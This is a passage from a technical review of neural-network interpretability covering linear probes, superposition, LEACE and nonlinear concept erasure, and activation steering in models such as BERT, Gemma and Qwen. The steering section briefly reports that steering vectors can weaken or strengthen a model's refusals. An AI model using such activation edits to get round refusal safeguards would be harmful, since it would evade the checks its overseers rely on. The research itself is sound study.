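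They also built a toy version in which each symbol is 0.4 times as large as the one before. Suppose that the 30 symbols have perpendicular directions, which is possible in 64 dimensions. The readout along the direction for "a" is then:

| Positions of "a" | Readout |
|---|---|
| first only | 1 |
| second only | 0.4 |
| first and second | 1.4 |
| third only | 0.16 |

A probe for "a is in second place" must output yes when the readout for "a" is 0.4 or 1.4 and no when it is 0.16 or 1, so a single threshold cannot work. Using the other symbols' directions as well does not help. In two-symbol sequences made up only of "a" and "b", the readouts for "a" and "b" always add up to 1.4, so the readout for "b" adds no information.

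Csordás and colleagues conclude that this code falls outside the linear representation hypothesis because a vector's size, not its direction, shows the position. But a defender of the hypothesis can treat "a in first place" and "a in second place" as separate yes-or-no features. The toy network's activation vector is then a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, so the storage is linear. On this view, the probe fails because up to nine features share one direction and interfere with one another.

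The trained networks behaved much as this account predicts. To replace one symbol, the researchers added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the position but not for the rest of the sequence. The networks with 64 units then repeated the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers fixed the main parameters that set the scale for each position, success fell to 21 per cent. So the symbols' contributions are approximately additive, as they would be under linear storage.

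However, the random-overlap law does not describe this interference. The first symbol in the toy code is 39 times as large as the fifth, and the first four symbols together interfere with the fifth as much as about 1,800 features of its own strength would. All the later symbols together interfere with the first only as much as 0.2 features of its strength would. A linear probe should therefore read the first symbol well and later ones badly. The 1 per cent score cannot show this, because it counts only sequences that the probe gets entirely right.

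A shortage of dimensions did not force the networks to use such a code. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so they could not easily remove one symbol at a time from memory. These networks had the same 64 units and the same task, but a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of their sequences, compared with 1 per cent for the original networks. How a network stores a sequence can therefore depend on how it will later read it.

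A linear probe's improvement with network width is weak evidence for interference unless researchers also check how the wider network stores the concept. Here, the linear probe's score rose from 1 per cent in networks with 64 units to 31 per cent with 128, 89 per cent with 256 and 99 per cent with 1,024. But the successful edits in wide networks showed that those networks stored different positions in different dimensions, so the probe improved at least partly because the encoding had changed.

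A defender who counts the onion code as linear has to accept that linear storage does not guarantee separate directions for different features. She then cannot expect linear probes to find those features, or steering to change one position without affecting others that contain the same symbol. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether onion codes occur in transformers. They think it possible, because large language models also have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they note that an onion code is better suited to reading a sequence in order than to looking up arbitrary items.

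### Wrong labels, too little data and badly chosen concepts

A probe can also score poorly for reasons other than interference or nonlinear encoding, such as wrong labels in the test data. If one in six labels is wrong at random, a probe that is right 95 per cent of the time will score only 80 per cent. A defender who used the noise law to infer the number of active features from that score would get 1,450, even though most of the measured errors come from the wrong labels.

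Researchers can check whether wrong labels explain the probe's errors by having other people relabel a sample of the texts without seeing the probe's answers. If so, many of the answers counted as errors should turn out to be correct. Wrong labels in the training data also make the probe's direction less accurate. If one label in six is wrong, a probe based on the difference between average activations is about as accurate as one trained on less than half as many correctly labelled texts.

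Too little training data can also make the backwards calculation misleading. With 200 training texts that contain the concept and 200 that don't, the formula for a probe based on averages gives 80 per cent accuracy with only about 330 other active features in 4,096 dimensions. In that case, ten times as many texts should raise the accuracy to about 93 per cent, and unlimited data to 96 per cent. If there are 1,450 active features instead, such a probe cannot exceed 80 per cent with any amount of data.

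More data does not help a linear probe if all of it contains the same combinations of features. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, increasing the number of training samples from 100 to 1,000 greatly improved the directions that sparse coding learned, but the linear probe still did badly on new combinations. Researchers therefore need to vary what appears alongside the concept as well as collect more texts.

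Badly chosen labels are harder to detect because they can be correct and still describe something the network does not store directly. In the Othello case that Lee and colleagues describe, linear probes did badly with the labels black and white, but a nonlinear probe succeeded. The network stored whether each piece was "mine" or "the opponent's", and the nonlinear probe could combine this with whose turn it was to work out the colour. Before deciding between interference and nonlinear encoding, a researcher should look for a second variable, like the turn in Othello, that predicts the probe's errors.

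## Concept information that survives linear erasure

If a network represents a concept along one direction, removing that direction should delete the concept. When a probe still detects traces of the concept afterwards, superposition interference does not explain them, although a defender of the linear representation hypothesis might cite it, as she would for a probe's errors. Interference adds noise to a readout, which can explain why a probe misses a concept that is present.

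### How LEACE works

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) introduced the standard linear eraser, least-squares concept erasure. The eraser multiplies every activation vector by a fixed matrix P and adds a constant vector. Afterwards, no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

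This guarantee holds exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. If French texts and other texts have the same average, a linear probe has the same average output for both groups. With a convex loss, variation around an average cannot lower the expected loss, so the probe would do at least as well with a constant guess equal to its average output. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can reduce its cross-entropy loss by putting a small weight on the difference.

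A yes-or-no concept has two averages, which differ by a vector δ. The eraser turns this difference into Pδ, so it satisfies the guarantee if Pδ = 0. LEACE therefore removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and it removed 17 directions for 18 parts of speech.

Many matrices satisfy Pδ = 0, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it replaces y with

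y − δ × w·(y − μ) / (w·δ), where w = C⁻¹δ.

Here μ is the average activation vector and C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w points in the same direction as the probe vector from a least-squares regression. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the probe vector but subtracts it along δ.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances 1 and 4, and δ = (1, 1). A perpendicular projection along δ moves the activation vectors by a mean squared distance of 2.5. LEACE uses w = (1, ¼), which gives less weight to the noisier activation, and the mean squared distance is 1.6.

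Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on activations from the language model BERT for short biographies. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict the person's gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### Why overlap does not cause leakage

Under two conditions, a linear eraser also defeats nonlinear readers. The network has to write the concept along a single direction a, and the concept's value z has to be independent of all other features. Let r be the sum of the other features' contributions, so that

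y = za + r.

If the eraser maps a to zero, the activations become

Py = zPa + Pr = Pr.

Since r does not depend on z, neither does Pr. No decoder, however complicated, can predict z from it better than by guessing.

The proof holds for any number of features and doesn't require the other features' directions to be perpendicular to a. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, for instance, removing a₁ leaves only the difference between features 2 and 3, which contains no information about feature 1 even though all three directions overlap heavily.

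LEACE finds the right direction in this case. The other features have the same average whether or not the concept is present, so they cancel when the averages are subtracted, and the difference δ equals a.

In practice, researchers estimate δ from a limited number of texts, and the other features do not cancel completely. The eraser then removes a slightly wrong direction. Suppose that 100 other features are active in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, and that a researcher fits the eraser to n texts with the concept and n without it. Under the assumptions of the square-root law, about √(2k/(n + 2k)) of the concept vector's length remains, and a new linear probe with plenty of training data could reach these accuracies on balanced data:

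| Texts per group (n) | Length remaining | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 56% |

This leakage comes from the sampling of texts and would occur even if all the feature directions were perpendicular. Fitting the eraser to more texts reduces it. Testing the eraser on the texts used to fit it cannot reveal the leakage because LEACE passes that test by construction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

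### Erasing the probe vector

Leakage also occurs if a researcher removes the wrong vector altogether. A probe vector need not equal the representation vector, since a well-trained probe avoids directions that other features use. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, removing the component along b turns a into a − 0.6b, which has a length of

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

The old probe now always outputs zero, but 80 per cent of the concept vector's length remains. In the layer with 100 other active features, a new linear probe would be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

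An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes its weight vectors and repeats this on what is left. If each round left 80 per cent of the remaining length, 11 per cent of the original would remain after ten rounds. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, yet a linear classifier still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

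A researcher can test whether she removed the wrong vector by starting again from the original activations and removing δ instead. If the leakage disappears, the choice of vector caused it. She needs to train a new probe for this test, because the old one would fail whether or not the leakage remained.

### Other features that depend on the concept

The proof of complete erasure also fails if other features depend on the concept. Suppose that 30 per cent of French texts mention Paris, compared with 10 per cent of other texts, and that all other features are independent of the language. The network writes "mentions Paris" along p. The difference between the averages is then

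δ = a + 0.2p.

LEACE maps δ to zero, so Pa equals −0.2Pp. The French direction has not vanished but now points against the Paris direction. Measured in units of Pp, the erased activations contain these values:

| Text | Share of its language group | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|
| French, no mention of Paris | 70% | −0.2 |
| French, mentions Paris | 30% | 0.8 |
| Other, no mention of Paris | 90% | 0 |
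| Other, mentions Paris | 10% | 1 |

Both groups have the same mean, 0.1, as LEACE requires. But a nonlinear classifier can identify the language of every text from these four values. Even a weighted sum with a hand-picked threshold does well, since every text below −0.1 is French, and 70 per cent of the French texts fall there. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers convex losses but not the error rate of a classifier with a threshold.

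Interference makes this leakage harder to exploit. With 100 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, which makes −0.2 harder to distinguish from 0.

Removing *a* instead of δ would delete the French direction, but the Paris feature would remain and still help predict the language. A critic could not cite the fact that the language is still predictable as evidence that the French direction had survived.

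He and colleagues prove that a linear eraser cannot avoid this problem. In the example, suppose it gave French and other texts the same average among texts that mention Paris, and again among those that do not. The average would then depend only on whether a text mentions Paris. Since French texts mention Paris more often, the overall averages for the two languages would still differ by

0.2 × (average with Paris − average without Paris).

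If a text's language is correlated with its Paris label, an eraser that keeps any linear information about Paris must also leave some about the language, either across all texts or among texts with the same Paris label. LEACE removes the linear information about language across all texts, so some remains among texts with the same Paris label.

One study tested LEACE on activations from four image models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. In all four models, a classifier could still detect the erased attribute among images with the same value for the other attribute. Tests on all the images together missed more of this remaining information when the two attributes were more strongly associated. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, a classifier trained on all the images detected the tube less well than a prediction based only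 on the diagnosis, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

The BERT biographies provide similar evidence. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly labelled women's and men's biographies. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. Retraining apparently let the classifier use remaining differences between women and men within professions.

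A researcher can test for this kind of leakage by fitting the eraser to texts balanced so that French and non-French texts mention Paris equally often. Then δ equals a, and the leakage should disappear on balanced texts. But she can only balance features she knows about, so any leakage that remains may come from a correlated feature she overlooked.

### Traces in the length of normalised activations

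In models that rescale every activation vector to the same length, a concept that is present takes up part of that length, so the other features shrink slightly. Erasing the concept's direction afterwards does not undo this shrinkage.

By Pythagoras's theorem, if the full vector has a squared length of d and a perpendicular projection removes a component of size c, the remainder has a squared length of

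d − c².

Normalised activation vectors lie on a sphere, so a nonlinear probe can use the length of the remainder to work out the size of the deleted component, though not its sign. Something similar holds for any eraser that removes one direction. Each erased vector could have come from any point on a line, but a line crosses the sphere at no more than two points, so at most two original vectors are possible.

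With 100 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, c is about 6.4 when the concept is present and typically about 1 when it is absent. The remainder then has a length of about 63.7 when the concept is present and 64.0 when it is absent. A classifier would have to detect this half a per cent difference across thousands of coordinates, which an ordinary small neural network might fail to learn. The difference could still matter in practice, because Belrose and colleagues applied their erasers to language models immediately after normalisation.

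To rule this out, a researcher can rescale the erased vectors to a common length before training the nonlinear probe. If the eraser maps a to zero and adds no constant, the rescaled vector depends only on Pr, so this trace disappears. Any leakage that remains must have another cause.

### Concepts that occupy several directions

LEACE removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept even if the network uses more. Suppose that a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher erases the concept "weekend". The averages for weekends and weekdays differ along the line that runs between Saturday and Sunday. LEACE removes that line and leaves the perpendicular one, on which the days have these positions:

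- Saturday and Sunday: −0.43 and 0.43
- Monday and Friday: 0.97 and −0.97
- Tuesday and Thursday: 0.78 and −0.78
- Wednesday: 0.

The averages for weekends and weekdays are now both zero. But a probe that ignores the sign can still identify weekends perfectly, because only Saturday and Sunday have absolute values between 0.2 and 0.6.

Labelling all seven days solves the problem in this case, because LEACE then removes both dimensions of the circle. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could say that the network stores seven linear features and that "weekend" was a poorly chosen label.

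More detailed labels may not help if the concept affects only how widely the activations vary. For example, suppose one activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but a probe that squares the activation detects the concept every time. Researchers can find such cases by comparing the variances or full distributions of the two groups as well as their averages.

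### What complete erasure costs

Nonlinear erasers are designed to match the whole distributions of activations for different values of a concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that makes these distributions as hard to distinguish as possible. Its best version applies a form of LEACE first. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep.

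On BERT's 768-dimensional activations for biographies, nonlinear probes had these accuracies:

| Dimensions kept | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

If BERT represented gender along one direction, independently of everything else, removing that direction would have been enough to erase it. But gender was still slightly predictable after the eraser removed more than 600 dimensions. The experiment doesn't show why, though there are several possible reasons. Biographies contain names and pronouns that reveal gender, and some occupations are much more common among women than men. BERT also normalises these activations, and the search for a projection may delete more dimensions than necessary.

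The eraser worked less well on tweets, where the researchers tried to remove the difference between African-American English and Standard American English. Even with only 15 dimensions left, a nonlinear probe identified the dialect correctly 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 88.0 per cent before erasure. Erasure also reduced accuracy at predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad from 75.8 to 70.2 per cent. Saillenfest and Lemberger consider projections poorly suited to concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly.

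Information theory puts a limit on how much any eraser can preserve. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves this limit for a finite set of possible activation vectors, each of which belongs to only one value of the concept. If the output contains no information about the concept, the information it retains about the original activations is at most

H(X|A),

which is the uncertainty about the activation vector X that remains once one knows the concept's value A.

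For example, suppose there are 16 equally likely activation vectors, eight for women and eight for men. Identifying one of them takes 4 bits. If an eraser pairs each vector for a woman with a different vector for a man and maps both to the same output, eight outputs remain. They carry 3 bits and reveal nothing about gender. An eraser that preserved 3.5 bits would have to preserve at least half a bit about gender.

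Perfect erasure of a balanced yes-or-no concept might therefore remove only one bit of information, far less than the loss in the BERT experiment suggests. But the limit applies only to the total amount of information, not to which information survives. If nurses are usually women, for example, no eraser can remove all information about gender and fully preserve a person's occupation. Pairing vectors from different groups might also scramble the directions that linear probes and later layers use.

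### An erased quantity that became readable again

A concept can also reappear in a later layer after an eraser has removed it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a 12-block transformer that processes measurements and images of galaxies. They used it to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. The model bases this prediction partly on how spread out the galaxy's light is.

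They fitted a LEACE eraser to remove this quantity from the output of the first block. A linear probe explained 90.3 per cent of the quantity's variance there before erasure, and a new probe explained none afterwards, even for galaxies not used to fit the eraser. But after the attention step of the next block, a linear probe explained 90.9 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent without erasure.

AION-1 has 585 activation vectors for each galaxy, one for each measurement or patch of the image. Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average of these vectors, so its guarantee covered only the average. Information could remain in the differences between the vectors, and the next block could use it. Suppose that one vector contains a value x along some direction and another contains −x. Their average along that direction is always zero, so a probe on the average cannot find x. If an attention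 step combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.2x, which a linear probe can read.

Zhang and colleagues do not determine whether the model rebuilt the erased representation this way or formed a different one. In both cases, the result does not contradict the proof of complete erasure, which covers only what can be read from the erased vector itself. The result can also be explained without superposition.

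The erasure still affected the model. At the end of the encoder, a linear probe for redshift explained 86.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 91.8 per cent without erasure and 90.8 per cent after erasure with shuffled labels. The information that returned therefore did not fully replace what the eraser had removed.

To find the source of such a recovery, a researcher can fit the eraser to the individual vectors instead of their average. She can also erase the concept again in every later layer, fitting each eraser after the previous ones are applied. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. If the concept still returns within a block when the individual vectors contain no trace of it, she should look for another way the information reaches that block.

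### Damage to overlapping features

Erasing a feature damages others that overlap with it, although the overlap doesn't cause leakage. As in an ablation, an orthogonal projection removes a fraction ρ² of a feature's squared length, where ρ is the cosine between its direction and the erased one. If the two directions are opposite, the projection removes both features entirely.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested this in a small network that compressed 16 features, each present in 10 per cent of inputs, into four dimensions and then reconstructed them. The researchers fixed all 16 representation vectors, pointing those of features A and B in opposite directions, and trained only the part of the network that reads the features out.

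Before erasure, the network's output for B was higher on an input with B than on one without it in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. LEACE reduced this to 50.2 per cent, close to chance. But it also raised the mean squared error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Always outputting zero would give an error of about 0.041, so the network's output for A was no longer useful.

A linear eraser can preserve a second feature exactly as long as the two directions are not parallel. *SPLINCE*, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes in the same mathematical framework as LEACE, erases one concept while preserving the activations' covariance with another. For two independent features, this means that Pa₁ = 0 and Pa₂ = a₂. Samanta and colleagues prove that any such matrix must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

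1/√(1 − ρ²).

Preserving a feature that overlaps with the erased concept amplifies noise in some direction, by a factor of 1.15 when their cosine is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99.

In a large layer with random feature directions, erasing one direction should do very little damage to any other feature. If the layer stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the erasure removes 0.02 per cent of a typical feature's squared length and about 0.6 per cent of the worst-affected feature's. The total loss is equivalent to deleting about 244 features, but it is spread over the whole million. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis who attributes the loss of a particular ability to random overlap would therefore have to explain why the damage is so concentrated. A large overlap between related concepts would be a more likely cause.

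The choice of eraser strongly affects how well a language model predicts text afterwards. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Both methods erased the linear information about parts of speech, so much of the difference between their losses is probably due to damage to other information. Some of the increase with LEACE may also be due to such damage, because many other features of a text depend on parts of speech.

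Researchers can avoid the damage by suppressing a feature's output instead of removing its direction. Samanta and colleagues trained their network to stop reporting B while keeping the representation fixed. The network then detected B no better than chance, and its error for A stayed at 0.0203. The information about B was still there, however, and after the researchers restored a single bias to its earlier value, the output again ranked inputs with B above those without it in 82.0 per cent of comparisons.

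They then trained the network to improve only its other 15 outputs and allowed the representation to change. The length of B's representation vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to the activations only interfered with them, and training reduced it. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its vector did not shrink.

After this training, a linear probe could no longer detect B, scoring 50.8 per cent in the same kind of comparison, but a nonlinear probe based on decision trees scored 71.8 per cent. The remaining trace was probably detectable because the inputs were so sparse. In about a fifth of inputs, the other 15 features were all absent, so the activations were exactly zero unless B was present. When the researchers added a little random noise to the activations, the nonlinear probe's score fell to 50.6 per cent. Interference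 from many other active features might hide such a small trace in the same way.

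## Off-target effects of steering

Erasing a feature damages others whose directions overlap with it, and strengthening it can disturb them too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which making a model more concise also made it seem less expert, and in which steering it to comply with harmless requests weakened its refusals. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could attribute these side effects to interference. But accidental overlap can explain only a limited amount of the effect, because steering adds a single vector, whereas a probe's errors can build up from hundreds of active features.

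### What one push does to other readouts

Adding s times the representation vector aᵢ to the activation vector y changes the readout of another feature j to

bⱼ·(y + s·aᵢ) = bⱼ·y + s(bⱼ·aᵢ).

The side effect is the last term. It should grow in proportion to the strength s, reverse when s changes sign, and be larger for features whose probes overlap more with aᵢ. It should also be the same on every text, because y does not appear in it.

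Suppose that all feature and probe vectors have length 1 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. An unrelated probe typically overlaps with aᵢ by 1/64, the chance level, so a push of 10 units along aᵢ moves the probe's output by about 0.16. If the overlap is 0.3, the same push moves the output by 3, which is three times the reading for an active feature of value 1. A push of 10 is strong, since the whole activation vector has a length of only about 10 when 100 features are active with value 1.

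A shift of 0.16 is as large as the standard deviation of the interference from 100 active features, which a probe tolerates on ordinary texts. For a feature with a typical positive overlap, the push would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.07 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. A researcher who picked one unrelated concept in advance would hardly notice the change. But if the layer stores a million features, about 690 of them overlap with aᵢ by more than 0.05, and the push alone would lift their readings past the threshold of ½. These features would be an arbitrary mixture of concepts, which would differ in a separately trained network.

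Many small shifts could add up to a large change in behaviour. If a later step combines the readouts with fixed weights, the result is a dot product between the activations and a single vector, so the formula applies to that vector too. The result changes a lot only if the vector is long or overlaps with aᵢ by more than chance.

Chance overlap and overlap that reflects meaning therefore predict side effects that differ in size and in which concepts they affect. When a single push has a large effect on a concept that the researcher chose in advance, chance overlap can rarely explain it, so a defender of the linear representation hypothesis needs to appeal to overlap that reflects meaning or to another cause.

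### Side effects that follow meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts side effects in three sizes of the language model Gemma 3. They took 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, and found a direction for each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. They then edited the model's input vectors for 301 words. Each edit moved a word's vector along one scale by 35 per cent of the vector's length, then restored its original length. Before and after each edit, they asked the model questions such as whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel".

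The side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the edited scale and the scale in the question. In the smallest model (1 billion parameters), the probability of the answer changed by about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. The effects were smaller in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters but followed the same trend.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the cosines between scales were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. At a cosine of 0.3, steering a word along one scale moves it along the other by about 10 per cent of its vector's length, compared with about 0.5 per cent at the chance level in 4,096 dimensions. The cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in a survey of human ratings. The cosines therefore reflect meaning, and the side effects of steering increase with them.

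The overlap may still not cause the side effects. People associate beauty with kindness, and a model trained on their texts could link the two in a later layer even if their directions were perpendicular. A researcher could test this by removing the "beautiful" vector's component along the probe vector for "kind" and repeating the edit. If the side effect disappears, the overlap probably caused it, but if it remains, the model must connect the two concepts in some other way.

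Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits by Bhandari and co-authors in which making the steering vectors perpendicular did not eliminate the side effects. This result does not rule out interference, because the formula multiplies a steering vector by a probe vector, and perpendicular steering vectors can still overlap with each other's probes.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured side effects on a larger scale, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied 67 behaviours, including giving examples, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for.

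They applied each of these vectors at five strengths, positive and negative, while the model answered up to 96 prompts. Another language model scored every answer on all the behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores and measured the side effect as the change along that line over the whole range of strengths. One human rater also scored examples of 15 behaviours, but agreed with the scoring model closely enough to meet the researchers' standard for only four. The scores are therefore better for comparing behaviours than as exact quantities.

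Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it make more unrequested suggestions.

The side effects were roughly proportional to steering strength. A statistical test detected curvature in 12 to 23 per cent of cases, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, but allowing for the curve improved the fit only slightly. The same lines were fitted to steering in both directions, so the side effects also tended to reverse when the steering direction was reversed.

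Chance overlap does not explain the size of these effects. A random vector overlaps with every probe by chance, and in a small control experiment, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median significant side effect was about 30 times as large. The comparison is imperfect because later layers might suppress random pushes more than pushes along directions the model uses. The experiment also could not detect most effects below about 0.1 points, so chance overlap may still cause side effects, but they are too small to matter here.

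The side effects also don't look like the result of chance overlap, which should resemble the shuffled data and differ between separately trained models. One trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in side effects, and it appeared in all three models. By a standard measure, the side effects varied along only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled the numbers.

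Meaningful overlap predicted side effects better, but not when measured by the cosine between two steering vectors. That cosine explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in held-out side effects in the three models, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23 per cent. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusals, so a low cosine does not guarantee that steering will leave refusals unchanged.

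The side effects of steering were often asymmetric, even though the cosine between two vectors is symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

Linear storage allows such asymmetry because a probe vector need not equal its feature's representation vector. For example, let

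- a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1),
- b₁ = (1, 0.3) and b₂ = (−0.3, 1).

Each unit added along a₂ raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.3, and each unit added along a₁ lowers the readout of feature 2 by 0.3. Better probes exist in this small case, but not for every feature of a layer in superposition.

Ong and colleagues also tested the product in the formula. They trained linear probes on unsteered answers and multiplied each steering vector by each probe vector. In a further version, they first used a linear map, also fitted to unsteered text, to estimate what the steering vector would become four or five layers later. They then predicted the ranking of side effects for behaviours whose own results they had held back. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 no relation:

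| Basis of the prediction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector times probe vector | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The same after the map to a later layer | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured change in the later layer times probe vector | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Measured change times a vector fitted to other steering results | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
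| Estimated ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The product with the probe vector predicted the ranking better than the cosine did in both Gemma models, as the formula suggests, but it left most of the ranking unexplained. The probes were the main weakness. Even the true change in the later layer's activations predicted little when the researchers read it with probes trained on ordinary text. It predicted much more when they fitted the readout vectors to the results of other steering experiments. The direction that best detects a behaviour may therefore differ from the one that controls it.

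The mapped version was also only slightly better than the cosine at predicting whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 75 per cent for the cosine.

### Crowded and nearly orthogonal directions

Overlap can also add to the effect the researcher wants. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, reasoned that a push of strength s along one SAE entry's direction also pushes a neighbouring entry by about s times the cosine between the two directions. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, an entry in a crowded region should need a smaller push.

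They tested this on refusals, mainly in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each entry, they tried several steering strengths and found the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.546, so more crowded entries tended to need weaker steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was no stronger than −0.266. It was close to zero in a late layer of the smaller Gemma model and among the entries of Qwen3-8B that could change refusals at all.

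In the 9-billion-parameter model, the neighbours of easily steered entries were also about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the refusal-related entries. But the easily steered entries might themselves have pointed more towards refusal. An SAE can also split one feature into several similar entries, in which case a push that affects the neighbours is not interference between different concepts. Khan and colleagues did not measure effects on other behaviours, so their results cannot show whether crowded entries cause more side effects.

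If overlap causes side effects, reducing it should reduce them. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference between the output after an ideal, isolated push and the model's actual output. They measure it as an average squared difference in probabilities and assume that the model reads each feature along its own representation vector. The part of the limit due to the push is proportional to

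s² × (sum of the squared overlaps with the other features).

For a push of 10 and a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 24,400. The squared difference between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the limit is uninformative for such a layer unless the output responds extremely weakly to the features. The limit guarantees small side effects when overlaps are small enough, but it does not show that larger overlaps cause large ones.

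They then used the SAEs they had trained for Gemma 2 2B with different penalties on overlap. In 30 mathematics problems, they switched off the entry for one male first name and switched on the entry for another, trying all combinations of 12 names. The intended effect, that the model included the new name, occurred 62.2 per cent of the time without a penalty and 74.9 per cent with the strictest one.

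The evidence on side effects was mixed. The share of the original answer that survived the swap, in the same order, was 76.3 per cent without a penalty, 74.6 and 73.0 per cent with two intermediate penalties, and 77.3 per cent with the strictest. A second measure, how much the set of active SAE entries changed, also improved only at the strictest penalty. Overlap fell with every increase in the penalty, so if overlap were the main cause of the side effects, they should have fallen each time too. The researchers also retrained the SAE and the language model for each penalty, which could have changed the results in other ways.

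### Steering vectors contaminated by their examples

So far, the steering vector has been the true representation vector aᵢ. In practice, researchers usually add a multiple of δ, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and δ can also contain other features.

In the earlier example, where French texts mention Paris more often than other texts, δ was a + 0.2p. Adding 10δ to the activations therefore increases "mentions Paris" by 2 units, even if the French and Paris directions are perpendicular. This is about 13 times the typical shift from chance overlap. The model might start writing about Paris because the researcher added the Paris direction, not because the two features interfere.

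As with erasure, balancing the examples would remove the contamination but not the interference, which depends on a itself. Contamination should vary with the source of the examples, so a researcher can find features she did not think to balance by comparing vectors from several independent sets.

Small samples also contaminate the steering vector. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied this using artificial activations for which they knew the true direction. They varied the number of stored features, the number active at once (from 20 to 120) and the maximum overlap allowed between features, and computed each steering vector from 400 pairs of examples. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, R, by dividing the squared length of δ by the total variance within the two groups of examples.

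R had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between δ and the true direction, but of only −0.01 with the largest allowed overlap. The strong correlation follows largely from statistics. With n independent examples in each group, sampling error adds about 1/n of the within-group variance to the squared length of δ, so if nothing else contaminates the vector,

cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(nR).

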